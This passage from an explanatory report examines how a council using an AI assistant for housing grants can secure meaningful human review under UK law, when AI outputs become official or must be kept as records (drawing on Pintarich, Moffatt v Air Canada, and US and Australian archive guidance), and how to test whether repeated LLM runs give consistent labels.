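UK data protection law now makes a similar distinction between real and nominal reviewers. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions about people, and the changes took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The rules apply to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Refusing a housing grant would almost certainly count.

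The word "meaningful" makes the council's test stricter than the one the same Act sets for the intelligence services. A decision by those services does not count as entirely automated if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so an officer who could have intervened but never looked at the decision would satisfy the test. Under the council's test, according to the legal publisher Chambers, the person's involvement must be active and genuine, and they must have the authority to change the outcome and be able to influence it before it takes effect.

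If the senior officer's review does not meet that standard, the refusal is solely automated, even if it carries an officer's name. The council may still be allowed to make it, because the Act relaxed the earlier restrictions. But it must tell the applicant about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO (the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection) has quoted European guidance that the person who intervenes must have the authority and capability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. An officer who only reread the assistant's quotation from edition 6 would not meet that guidance.

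Stricter rules apply when a significant decision uses special category data, which includes health information. The council's old guidance exempted disabled applicants from the income limit, so some assessments would rely on health information. The council could leave those decisions entirely to software only if the applicant had explicitly consented to the processing on which the decision was based, or if a narrower condition applied, such as a legal power to make the decision combined with a substantial public interest.

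The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement in detail. It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March, is meant to inform a later statutory code. In a draft impact assessment in May 2026, the ICO reported evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

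In an earlier statement, the ICO said that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog. It also said that decisions may count as solely automated where reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it. Routine agreement alone would be poor evidence of whether they had assessed it, since a reviewer should usually agree with an accurate assistant. For the council, a note of which edition the officer consulted and the results of tests with planted errors would be much better evidence of a real review than a count of approvals.

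## Deciding whether an output is official and must be kept

Even when an officer with the right authority reviews a case, the council may send out something the officer never approved. Letter-writing software can add a sentence that nobody reads, and a chatbot can make a promise before any officer is involved. The council then has to decide whether those words count as its own decision or statement and, separately, whether it must keep them as a record. The label "not eligible" on a caseworker's screen is not the council's decision, but the council should keep it if an officer relied on it to refuse a grant.

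### A tax letter that nobody read

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a letter produced from a computer template, a much simpler tool than a language model. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. In November 2014, his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer who handled the request, spoke to Pintarich by phone. According to Celantano's note, he asked Pintarich to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered being told that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank.

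Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter the system produced before it went out. In it, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which included estimated interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him he still owed the rest of the interest. In 2016 it cancelled part of that interest, partly because the letter had misled him.

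Pintarich argued that the office had used its power to cancel the interest in December 2014, so it could not decide the matter again. All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that his payment would clear both the tax and the interest, but he lost by two to one.

The majority, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that there was a decision to cancel the interest only if someone had reached a conclusion through a mental process and an outward act had expressed it. They took this test from an earlier refugee case. The letter could serve as the outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. Celantano, the only officer considering the request, wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much, and he was still considering the request after the letter went out. He had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but the majority treated that as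 a separate matter.

The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable. They thought such a mismatch would be rare, and that an agency would usually need evidence that its letter did not reflect a real conclusion.

Justice Kerr disagreed. He would have asked whether the officer acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had the legal power to cancel the interest, the office had given him the request, and he meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it unread. The result might be a bad decision, but the agency should not be able to disown it by pointing to the officer's private intentions. Pintarich's bank had also relied on the letter when it lent him the money.

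The majority's test prevents a faulty template from cancelling debts on thousands of accounts that nobody has considered. But Kerr pointed out that an agency can sometimes treat a decision as having no legal effect if it involved a serious legal error. The tax office had chosen not to argue this, so the court could not decide the case on that basis.

Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because automated systems were already making decisions without any human thought. His doubt looks stronger now that the tax office plans to explore AI that helps officers draft correspondence and reasons, as described in *Second Commissioner Kirsten Fish's speech at the CPA Tax Forum 2026* (Fish, 2026). Each draft is another opportunity for an officer to send text without reading it. Fish also promised that a person will always make decisions that adversely affect taxpayers' rights, but that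 promise would not have covered the letter to Pintarich because it was in his favour.

### A chatbot's wrong advice about a refund

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Relying on the reply, Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within days, but the airline would not refund the difference. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

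The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The airline had to owe Moffatt a duty of care, which it did because Moffatt was its customer. Its statement had to be untrue or misleading, and it had to have been negligent in making it. Moffatt had to have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, answered that customers had no reason to know which part of the site was accurate. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

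Air Canada also argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02.

### Why the outcomes differ

Pintarich had to prove that an officer had exercised a legal power, so the majority looked at what the officer had concluded. Moffatt had to prove that the airline had been careless and that this had cost money. Presumably nobody at Air Canada had decided to offer refunds after travel either, but Moffatt's claim did not require such a decision.

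The two also wanted different remedies. Pintarich wanted the court to treat most of the interest as already cancelled. The tribunal awarded Moffatt compensation for the difference between the fare paid and the reduced fare. That is close to what the chatbot had promised, but the tribunal did not order the airline to honour the promise.

The cases therefore do not show that companies must answer for their computers' statements while governments need not. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to rely on contract or estoppel, a rule that can stop someone going back on a statement another person relied on. He then tried to add both claims, but all three judges refused because the tax office would have run the trial differently if he had raised them earlier. Kerr thought the claims had potential merit. Pintarich might still have struggled to show that relying on the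 letter had harmed him, because about A$822,000 of the money he borrowed went on tax he already owed.

The tax ruling came from a full appeal bench, so single judges of the Federal Court of Australia must follow it. But its scope is limited, because the majority accepted that their two-part test might not suit every issue, and both sides had agreed that cancelling the interest required a decision.

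The airline ruling has much less legal force. According to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, the tribunal is an online body that handles some claims worth up to C$5,000. Its rulings do not bind the courts. Air Canada sent an employee to represent it and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A company with clear terms and a better-prepared case might do better. Neither ruling binds an English court, but the council could face both kinds of claim.

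### Later rulings and Australian reforms

In 2026, another full bench of the Australian court ruled on what counts as a decision, in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten*. According to *Actions speak louder than intent*, a summary by the law firm Moray & Agnew, whether conduct is a decision made under legislation depends largely on the objective character of the act. The decision-maker's belief is relevant but not decisive. This is closer to Kerr's approach, but it may not change the result for a letter like Pintarich's. The ruling is about which government actions people can challenge, and the majority in the tax case had said that rulings on that subject were of little help with its own question.

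Legislation can treat a computer's output as a person's decision, so that nobody has to prove a human reached a conclusion. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises agencies seeking new federal laws that a system needs express legal authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. The law must also nominate, by position or title, someone with ultimate responsibility, and it usually provides that the system's decision "is taken to be made by" that person. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions.

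Such a provision would have helped Pintarich only if it covered the template, which Celantano was using just to write a letter. The same problem applies to AI tools that draft letters but have no legal authority to make decisions.

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a bill that goes further. It would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations" in Australia's disability insurance scheme. The bill's explanatory memorandum defines these to include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind, so the law would let a computer supply the very element that the majority found missing in 2014. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objects that the bill would automate decisions that ordinarily depend on human judgement, and would make them harder to review.

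Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. A royal commission recommended a legal framework after Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully recovered welfare debts by computer. The government has since made its attorney-general responsible for developing one, but Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, noted on 5 November 2026 that there was still no date for a draft. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), and it was still before the lower house. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements.

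From 10 December 2026, according to Mondaq, any organisation covered by Australia's privacy principles must state in its privacy policy whether it uses software to make, or largely shape, decisions that significantly affect people. This will help people find out that software was involved, but it doesn't determine whether a letter binds the organisation that sent it.

### When the housing letter becomes official

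The council can avoid much of this trouble by specifying which event makes an output official. For the housing grant, that event could be an authorised officer approving the exact text of a letter in the case system. The software would then send that text unchanged. Before the officer approves it, the assistant's label is a suggestion and its letter is a draft. In a dispute, the approval helps to show that a person reached a conclusion and that the letter expresses it.

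If the assistant sent the refusal to the applicant on £29,200 by itself, a court that followed the Australian majority might find that nobody had refused the grant. The application would then still be undecided, and the applicant might have no refusal to appeal against. Under Kerr's approach, the letter could count as a refusal, and the applicant could challenge it for using the wrong income limit.

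The assistant's draft award letter promised payment within 14 days, but the guidance set that target only for decisions. If an officer approved the letter, the award would be valid, but the statement about the payment date would be wrong. An applicant who relied on it and lost money might bring a claim like Moffatt's. The approving officer should therefore check the letter's other statements as well as the result.

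The council also needs rules for any chatbot on its website, because no officer approves each answer. A notice that answers are for information only might help the council's defence, but Moffatt's case suggests that a link to the correct page would not be enough. For the income limit, it would be safer for the chatbot to show the approved page than to compose its own answer.

The council would also want its own copy of what the chatbot told people. In Moffatt's case, the evidence of the chatbot's wording was a screenshot the customer had taken.

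### What US agencies must keep

The US National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains when federal agencies must treat AI material as a record. The government's acting chief records officer sent it to agencies on 21 August 2026 (Fischer, 2026). Under its main rule, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record.

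Under the law, recorded information is a federal record only if it passes two tests. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or have reason to, because it is evidence of the agency's activities or contains useful information. Whether AI material passes depends on the circumstances, including whether the agency

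- used it in official business
- relied on it in making a decision
- circulated it to others
- brought it into the agency's systems
- controlled it
- needs it to meet a business or legal obligation.

The guidance does not give these factors weights or say how many an item needs.

Two scenarios show how the factors work. In the first, an employee asks an AI platform some early questions for a white paper and leaves its history feature on in case she wants to look back at the answers. Her assignment then changes. She never saves the answers in an agency system, shares them or uses them, so they are probably not records. If she had sent one of them to colleagues as background for the paper, the case for treating it as a record would be much stronger.

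In the second scenario, an agency keeps a log of everything its employees do on its AI platform. The security team suspects one employee of misusing resources, copies that person's log entries from a certain period and uses them in an investigation. The copy has become a federal record because the agency's own rules require such material to go in the case file, but the original log did not become one just because the agency kept it.

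The second scenario shows a weakness in relying on later use. If the agency had deleted the log a week earlier, the security team would have had nothing to copy. An agency therefore has to choose how long to keep material that is not yet a record, and these rules don't set a period.

It is unclear whether an answer counts as a record if an official reads it on a supplier's website, relies on it and never saves it. The National Archives and Records Administration treats reliance on an output as a reason to consider it a record, but its list of likely records includes outputs only if an agency has saved them in its own system. It also warns that information left on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude has not necessarily been "received" by the agency. Officials should not use this to avoid keeping records, because the law also covers information that an agency ought to preserve. It is sensible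 to save any answer that affects a decision.

An agency may destroy a record only under an approved schedule, which sets how long to keep that type of record. Agencies need to keep two types only briefly. A transitory record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for any financial or legal obligation. The agency may destroy it as soon as nobody needs it. An intermediary record is one that staff use to create a later record, and they may destroy it once the later record exists. A saved AI transcript used to write the official minutes would probably be an intermediary record.

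For other records produced with AI, the schedule depends on what the item is. An email drafted with AI follows the rule for emails, and a final report follows the rule for reports.

Applying the intermediary rule too readily to the housing grant would be dangerous. The assistant's assessment contains the outdated passage that explains the refusal, but an officer might think it could be discarded once the refusal letter exists, because it helped to create that letter. The same US guidance requires record policies to protect the legal and financial rights of people affected by the government, which is a good reason to keep an assessment that led to a refusal.

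### How Australia's rule differs

As of December 2025, the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats AI-generated content that an Australian government agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record. How long the agency must keep it depends on its value, meaning its purpose, its content, and whether the agency has a business or legal need for it.

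Agencies may still destroy low-value material as a "normal administrative practice" when they no longer need it, if no specific retention rule covers it. The table compares how the two sets of rules would probably treat some common items.

| Item | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| An AI answer that nobody used | Not a record, so the agency may delete it at any time | A record, but the agency may destroy it when no longer needed |
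| An AI transcript used to write minutes of a routine meeting | An intermediary record if saved in an agency system, or a personal note if only its author used it | A record that the agency may destroy once it has accepted and filed the minutes |
| An AI summary that serves as the official minutes | A record, under the schedule for minutes | A record, under the rule for minutes, with a label if nobody checked it |
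| A final report drafted with AI | A record, under the schedule for reports | A record, under the rule for reports |

An American official has to decide whether material is a record, and may delete it without permission if it is not. In Australia the material is a record from the start, so an official needs a ground for destroying it. The results are often the same, but the Australian rule is safer when staff are unsure. It also makes more work, because agencies need policies that cover a large amount of trivial material.

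Australian agencies must keep outputs they rely on as the main evidence of what they did, particularly those that recommend or help make a decision. They must also keep outputs that contribute significantly to high-value or high-risk records. The more an agency relies on a system to make decisions, the more supporting material it needs to keep, possibly including the system's design and test results.

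### Prompts and drafts

Prompts are usually less important than outputs, and the National Archives of Australia expects agencies to be able to destroy most prompts. They matter when someone will have to explain how an output was produced. If an agency keeps a decision that AI wrote with little or no human input, it should link the decision to its prompt and sources. If technical problems prevent this, staff should at least note the sources in the metadata, the descriptive details stored with the record. If the agency's own risk assessment requires it to keep the prompts but it can't, it may have to reconsider whether AI is suitable for the job.

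The US guidance gives the example of a federal agency using AI to search for documents that members of the public have requested under freedom of information law. The agency may have to describe its search in a formal declaration, so it may decide to keep the search prompts in each case file. Without them, it would find it hard to show that it had designed the search properly.

Organisations can usually discard a rough draft once the final version exists. Australian agencies should consider keeping an AI draft if it formed a substantial basis for the final document, even when that document is fairly routine. This can include a good draft that needed little editing. Although such a draft is almost the same as the final version, it shows how much of the text came from the system. For the housing letter, the draft could also help show whether the officer had really considered the case.

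Drafts are most worth keeping when the officer changed the result. If the assistant drafted an award and the officer refused the grant, the council should keep the draft and the officer's reason, because an applicant who appealed would want to know why a person had overruled the system. If the officer only corrected the spelling of a street name, the council could discard the draft after sending the letter.

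### Labelling what nobody has checked

When an Australian agency accepts unreviewed AI output as a final record, it should note in the record's metadata that AI generated the content. For a transcript, the title or notes field should also show that the content is unconfirmed. The US guidance has no equivalent rule.

The label helps most when someone who did not create the record reads it later. Suppose the council's phone system transcribes a call with an applicant and writes "£39,200" where the applicant said "£29,200". An officer who finds the transcript filed as an ordinary call note may assume the figure is what the applicant said. A title such as "Call with applicant, 14 May, AI-generated transcript, unconfirmed" gives the officer a reason to check the payslips. Tools like this are spreading, and Fish said the Australian tax office was about to test one that transcribes and summarises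 calls.

A label in the title is lost when someone copies a sentence into another document. The council could have its software mark each page or paragraph of an unchecked transcript "unconfirmed". Once an officer has compared the transcript with the recording, they should replace the marker with their name and the date. Otherwise, staff will see "unconfirmed" on everything and learn to ignore it.

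### Why not keep everything

Organisations may want to keep every prompt, draft and answer because storage is cheap and nobody knows in advance which output will matter in a dispute. Keeping everything would also have protected the investigators in the second US scenario.

The main objection is privacy. The council's prompts are full of personal details, and UK data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. The amounts can be large. Fish reported that taxpayers send an average of 147 pages of evidence per audit, such as receipts and bank statements, to support their work expenses. If an AI tool reads all of it and the agency stores the full prompt, the agency will hold a second copy of those documents, often under weaker controls than the first. Where the case file already holds the documents, the council could store the text of the prompt with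 links to them and content hashes to show that they have not changed.

Keeping more drafts and prompts also gives the council more to search when someone requests information. An applicant can ask for their personal data, and anyone can ask a public body for information it holds, whether or not that information formally counts as a record. Someone at the council would then have to find the relevant material and remove other people's details. Staff may also stop using an approved tool for half-formed questions if they expect those questions to appear in a newspaper.

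But deleting material quickly can destroy evidence. The US guidance does not cover privacy or e-discovery, the search for electronic documents in a lawsuit. An agency that followed only its retention periods could destroy material that a court expected it to preserve. The council therefore needs a hold, an instruction to stop deletion when the council receives an appeal, a claim or a request for information, or has good reason to expect one.

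A reasonable compromise is to keep decision files for as long as records of other grant decisions and to delete general AI logs much sooner. If applicants had three months to appeal, the council might delete logs after six months unless a hold applied. The provenance record should stay in the decision file, since the council may discover an error long after it has deleted the logs.

### What goes in the housing file

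Neither country's archive rules bind an English council, but together they give it a workable way to sort its material.

| Item | Is it official? | Should the council keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| The label "not eligible", with its reason and quoted passage | No, it is a suggestion | Yes, if an officer relied on it |
| The letter as sent | Yes, it is the council's decision | Yes, for as long as other grant decisions |
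| A draft with only spelling corrections | No | Only until the letter has gone out |
| A draft award that an officer changed to a refusal | No | Yes, with the officer's reason |
| A caseworker's question about the meaning of a word, with an answer that nobody used | No | No |
| An unchecked transcript of the applicant's call | No | Yes, if it affected the assessment, with a label |
| A chatbot's answer to the applicant about the income limit | Yes, it is the council's statement | Yes, at least until the time for complaints and appeals has passed |

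The council must store the letter itself, because running the saved prompt again may produce different wording. It should also keep the chatbot's answer, even if the applicant never mentions it. If the chatbot gave the old limit of £28,000, some people with incomes just above that may never have applied, and the stored conversations may be the only way to find out how many people received that figure.

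## Testing whether repeated runs agree

If the assistant words its answer differently when it runs the same request again, this usually does little harm. But if the label changes, the applicant on £29,200 would get or lose the grant depending on when a caseworker ran the request. The council can check how often the label changes by sending the same application several times and comparing the results.

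### Why identical requests get different answers

The most familiar cause of disagreement between runs is sampling, the software's partly random choice among likely next words. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is, and at 0 the software should always take the most likely word. Many customers can't use temperature 0, which people often assume makes a system repeatable. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular service. Eight rejected temperature 0, four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it, and two ran at 0.

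Even at temperature 0, computer arithmetic can change the answer. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 has no effect either. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A model does a huge number of additions for each word. Its server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many people are using the service, can change the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that word.

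Repeated runs can disagree because the search tool retrieves different passages for the model. Comparing a question with every passage in a large collection is slow, so many search tools use an approximate index, which finds close matches by checking only some of the passages. Suzuki repeatedly built such indexes from the same 4,977 passages and searched each with the same 33 questions. With one tool, loading the passages in reverse order left only 5 of the 33 result lists unchanged, although a more thorough search setting removed the differences. With another, rebuilding the index in the same way changed the results for 3 questions. If the council reloaded its collection, the assistant might start finding edition 6 where it used to find edition 7.

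Providers can also make changes that customers never see. Suzuki cites a Google release note of 8 October 2026, under which requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash go automatically to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Caching, in which a provider saves its work on a prompt and reuses it when the same text arrives again, may have subtler effects. When Suzuki compared same-day answers from Gemini 3.6 Flash through one service, the text differed in 0.2 per cent of pairs where neither run had used saved work and in 99.8 per cent of pairs where exactly one had, although the labels matched in every pair. Caching made no such difference to OpenAI's models.

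### Setting up the test

The council first fixes the input so that every run receives exactly the same characters. If the form inserts today's date, runs on different days no longer test the same request. The assistant also must not see its earlier answers, because it may repeat them. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that a model shown its last answer may instead reverse it.

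Next the council records the configuration, meaning everything besides the input that can change an output. For software on its own servers, this includes the type of processor and the version and settings of the model and every supporting program. For a supplier's product, the council can record only what it can see: the service it used, the reported model version, the settings the service accepted or rejected, and the time of each run.

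The organisation then sends the same request several times on one day and again on other days. The same-day runs measure ordinary variation, and the later ones detect changes on the provider's side. It makes sense to include some busy hours, because traffic affects how requests are batched, which can change the output. If the assistant can send emails or make payments, the runs should use copies of the email and payment systems.

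Finally, the council compares the labels, the cited passages and the text separately. Two labels agree if they are the same. For passages, Suzuki treated two runs as agreeing if their quotations overlapped by at least one character in the same document. This rule is lenient, but it stops a slightly longer quotation of the same sentence from counting as a disagreement. A program can compare the text character by character. A run that returns nothing usable should count as different from the others, since an applicant would notice the difference.

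If the labels vary, the council can look for the stage that causes the variation. It runs the whole assistant five times, then sends the same saved prompt five times, with the retrieved passages already included. If the label varies only when the whole assistant runs, the search is the likely cause.

Five matching runs are weaker evidence than they look, because even if each run has a 45 per cent chance of departing from the usual answer, all five will give that answer about one time in 20. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a different answer is below 10 per cent, the council would need 29 matching runs of the same application. The number of different applications to test is part of the release decision.

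### Three ways to score the runs

Suppose the council has loaded edition 7 but left edition 6 in the collection. It runs the application from the person on £29,200 five times. Three runs return "not eligible" and two return the correct answer, "eligible".

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that give the same label. Five runs make ten pairs. Three pairs agree on "not eligible" and one pair agrees on "eligible", so the agreement is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The council can calculate this without knowing the right answer.

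Outcome consistency is based on whether each run succeeds or fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define it for a single task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average it over all tasks. Here two of the five runs succeed, so p is 0.4 and the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The table gives both measures for every possible result of five runs.

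| Runs with the right label | Pairwise agreement | Outcome consistency | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Right |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | Right |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.04 | Right |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | Wrong |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | Wrong |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Wrong |

With two labels and five runs, the lowest possible agreement score is 0.4. An assistant that chose labels by tossing a coin would average 0.5 for agreement and 0.2 for outcome consistency. The bottom half of the table mirrors the top half, so neither score measures whether the assistant is right.

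The chance that all k runs succeed is a stricter measure. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, that chance is pᵏ. With a success rate of 90 per cent, the chance that five runs all succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. So if five people applied in the same circumstances, the assistant would have a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one of them wrong. Researchers write this measure as pass^k, which is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Here, pass@k is 99.999 per cent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try five drafts and keep one that works, but pass^k suits the council better because it sends out every letter.

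The 59 per cent applies to an application on which each run has a 90 per cent chance of success. An assistant can also average 90 per cent by always getting 90 applications in a hundred right and always getting the other ten wrong, in which case 90 per cent of them will succeed five times in a row. Running each application once can't distinguish this from random error. The difference matters because repeated runs can expose random errors, whereas the ten permanent failures probably need a corrected source or a different system.

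Overall scores are a poor substitute for running each case repeatedly. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Its accuracy averaged 64.5 per cent and hardly varied between runs, but it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten to only 79 per cent of the questions. In a smaller test, the overall score can vary too. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) ran one model five times through 28 tasks controlling particle-physics software, and it passed between 13 and 16 of them.

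### Fourteen commercial deployments

Suzuki's experiment used a task much like the council's. Each prompt contained public FDA documents about blood glucose meters and a requirement from the agency's guidance. The model had to return a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a short reason and quoted evidence. In October 2026, Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services. Each model received 70 prompts through each service, five times a day on two consecutive days.

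One requirement was that a study use at least two meters and take at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" runs cited different studies in the same document.

No deployment returned the same text for every prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label. Ten did so within the first day. The other two, both routes to Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave stable labels throughout each day. One or two of their labels differed between the days, although the model's name had not changed, so a one-day test would have missed these differences.

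For seven of the deployments, the table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, on which the five first-day runs were not all the same. An API is a connection through which software sends requests to a model.

| Model and service | Label | Cited passages | Any part of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
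| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude API | 13 | 42 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

The cited passages changed on more prompts than the labels did in 12 of the 14 deployments, and on the same number in the other two. This matters because reviewers check the passages. Claude Haiku 5.5 through the Claude API gave the same label in all five runs on 57 prompts, but its cited passages differed between runs on 30 of those. At the council, two officers could approve the same refusal after reading different parts of the guidance.

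The two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 show why the recorded configuration should include the service. The model version and request settings were the same in both. The difference in labels (4 against 0) could be due to chance, but the differences in passages and text are too large to be.

Suzuki also tested two changes that a customer might hope would make repeated runs agree more often. The first was to reduce the reasoning that some models write before they answer, which eight deployments allowed. In seven of them, labels then changed on more prompts than before. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's API, the number rose from 14 to 42. The second was to shorten the prompts by replacing whole documents with six retrieved passages, which had mixed results. Three deployments returned identical text for all 49 of these prompts within a day, but nine gave different text for almost every one.

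The experiment did not measure how often the labels were right. It is also a poor basis for ranking the models, because they ran with different settings and Suzuki tested each for only two days. Suzuki works for GFLOPS, a Tokyo company that funded the study and sells AskDona Assessment, a system designed to return identical assessments every time. Suzuki is the named inventor on a provisional patent application for the system, and evidence that other services vary could help GFLOPS sell it. But this part of the study is fairly easy to check, since Suzuki has promised to publish every prompt and response, and the calls cost about $1,291 in total.

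### What batching does, and what it costs to control

Suzuki tested batching directly, using a server where nothing else needed to change. The server ran Gemma 4 31B, a model that anyone can download, and received the 70 prompts five times from eight senders at once. With ordinary batching, the text changed on 58 prompts and the label on 5. With batch-invariant inference, which stops other requests in the batch from affecting a request's arithmetic, all 350 outputs were identical to those from sending the prompts one at a time.

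This is good evidence that batching caused the variation on that server, but it does not show what caused the variation in the commercial services, which Suzuki could observe only from outside. The fix also made the 350 calls take 18 per cent longer, 65.9 minutes instead of 55.9. Another model Suzuki tried, Qwen3.8-27B, could not run with the fix.

AskDona applies the same idea to every stage, from reading scanned pages to checking quotations. Suzuki ran it on 337 documents to produce 776 assessments, then repeated the work after interruptions, in a different order, on another day and on another machine with the same type of processor. Every stage gave identical results. But on a different type of processor, 34 of the 776 labels changed, 30 of them with identical prompts. Nobody outside the company has yet reproduced these results.

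### How consistent agents are

An agent has more chances to vary, because each step affects the next. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which covers general assistant jobs such as web research and work with files. Another 26 tasks came from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it.

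Over 24 months of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The reliability score combines consistency between runs, tolerance of faults and rephrased instructions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts success. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. A supplier's claim that its new version is more accurate is therefore little evidence that it is more consistent.

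Part of this gap may come from the formula. An agent that fails a task every time has an outcome consistency of 1. If the agent gets a better model and succeeds half the time, its score falls to 0, even though it is more useful. Organisations should therefore read outcome consistency alongside the success rate. The study also covers only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, looked at where an agent's runs of the same task diverge. Six models each did ten runs of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60 per cent of the time.

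Yagubyan concludes that an organisation can catch most variation by monitoring the first two steps. That seems too optimistic for longer tasks, because even the hard tasks tested took only three tool calls on average, which left few later steps where runs could diverge. Such monitoring would also miss the 40 per cent of cases in which runs first diverged after the second step, and in a council that later step could be the payment.

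More usefully, Yagubyan found that 90 per cent of runs were correct where the agents used the most similar sequences of tools, against 61 per cent where the sequences were less alike. Differences in the details that agents passed to the tools, such as search terms and date formats, had no detectable link with success. The council should not extend this finding to bank account numbers or payment amounts, where a different value means a different payment. Vague requests made the details passed to tools less consistent, with agreement of 0.52 on a scale where 1 means identical, against 0.72 for clear requests. Rewriting vague requests may be the easiest improvement available. The study is an unreviewed paper by an independent researcher and used models that are now fairly old.

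### Whether smaller models are more consistent

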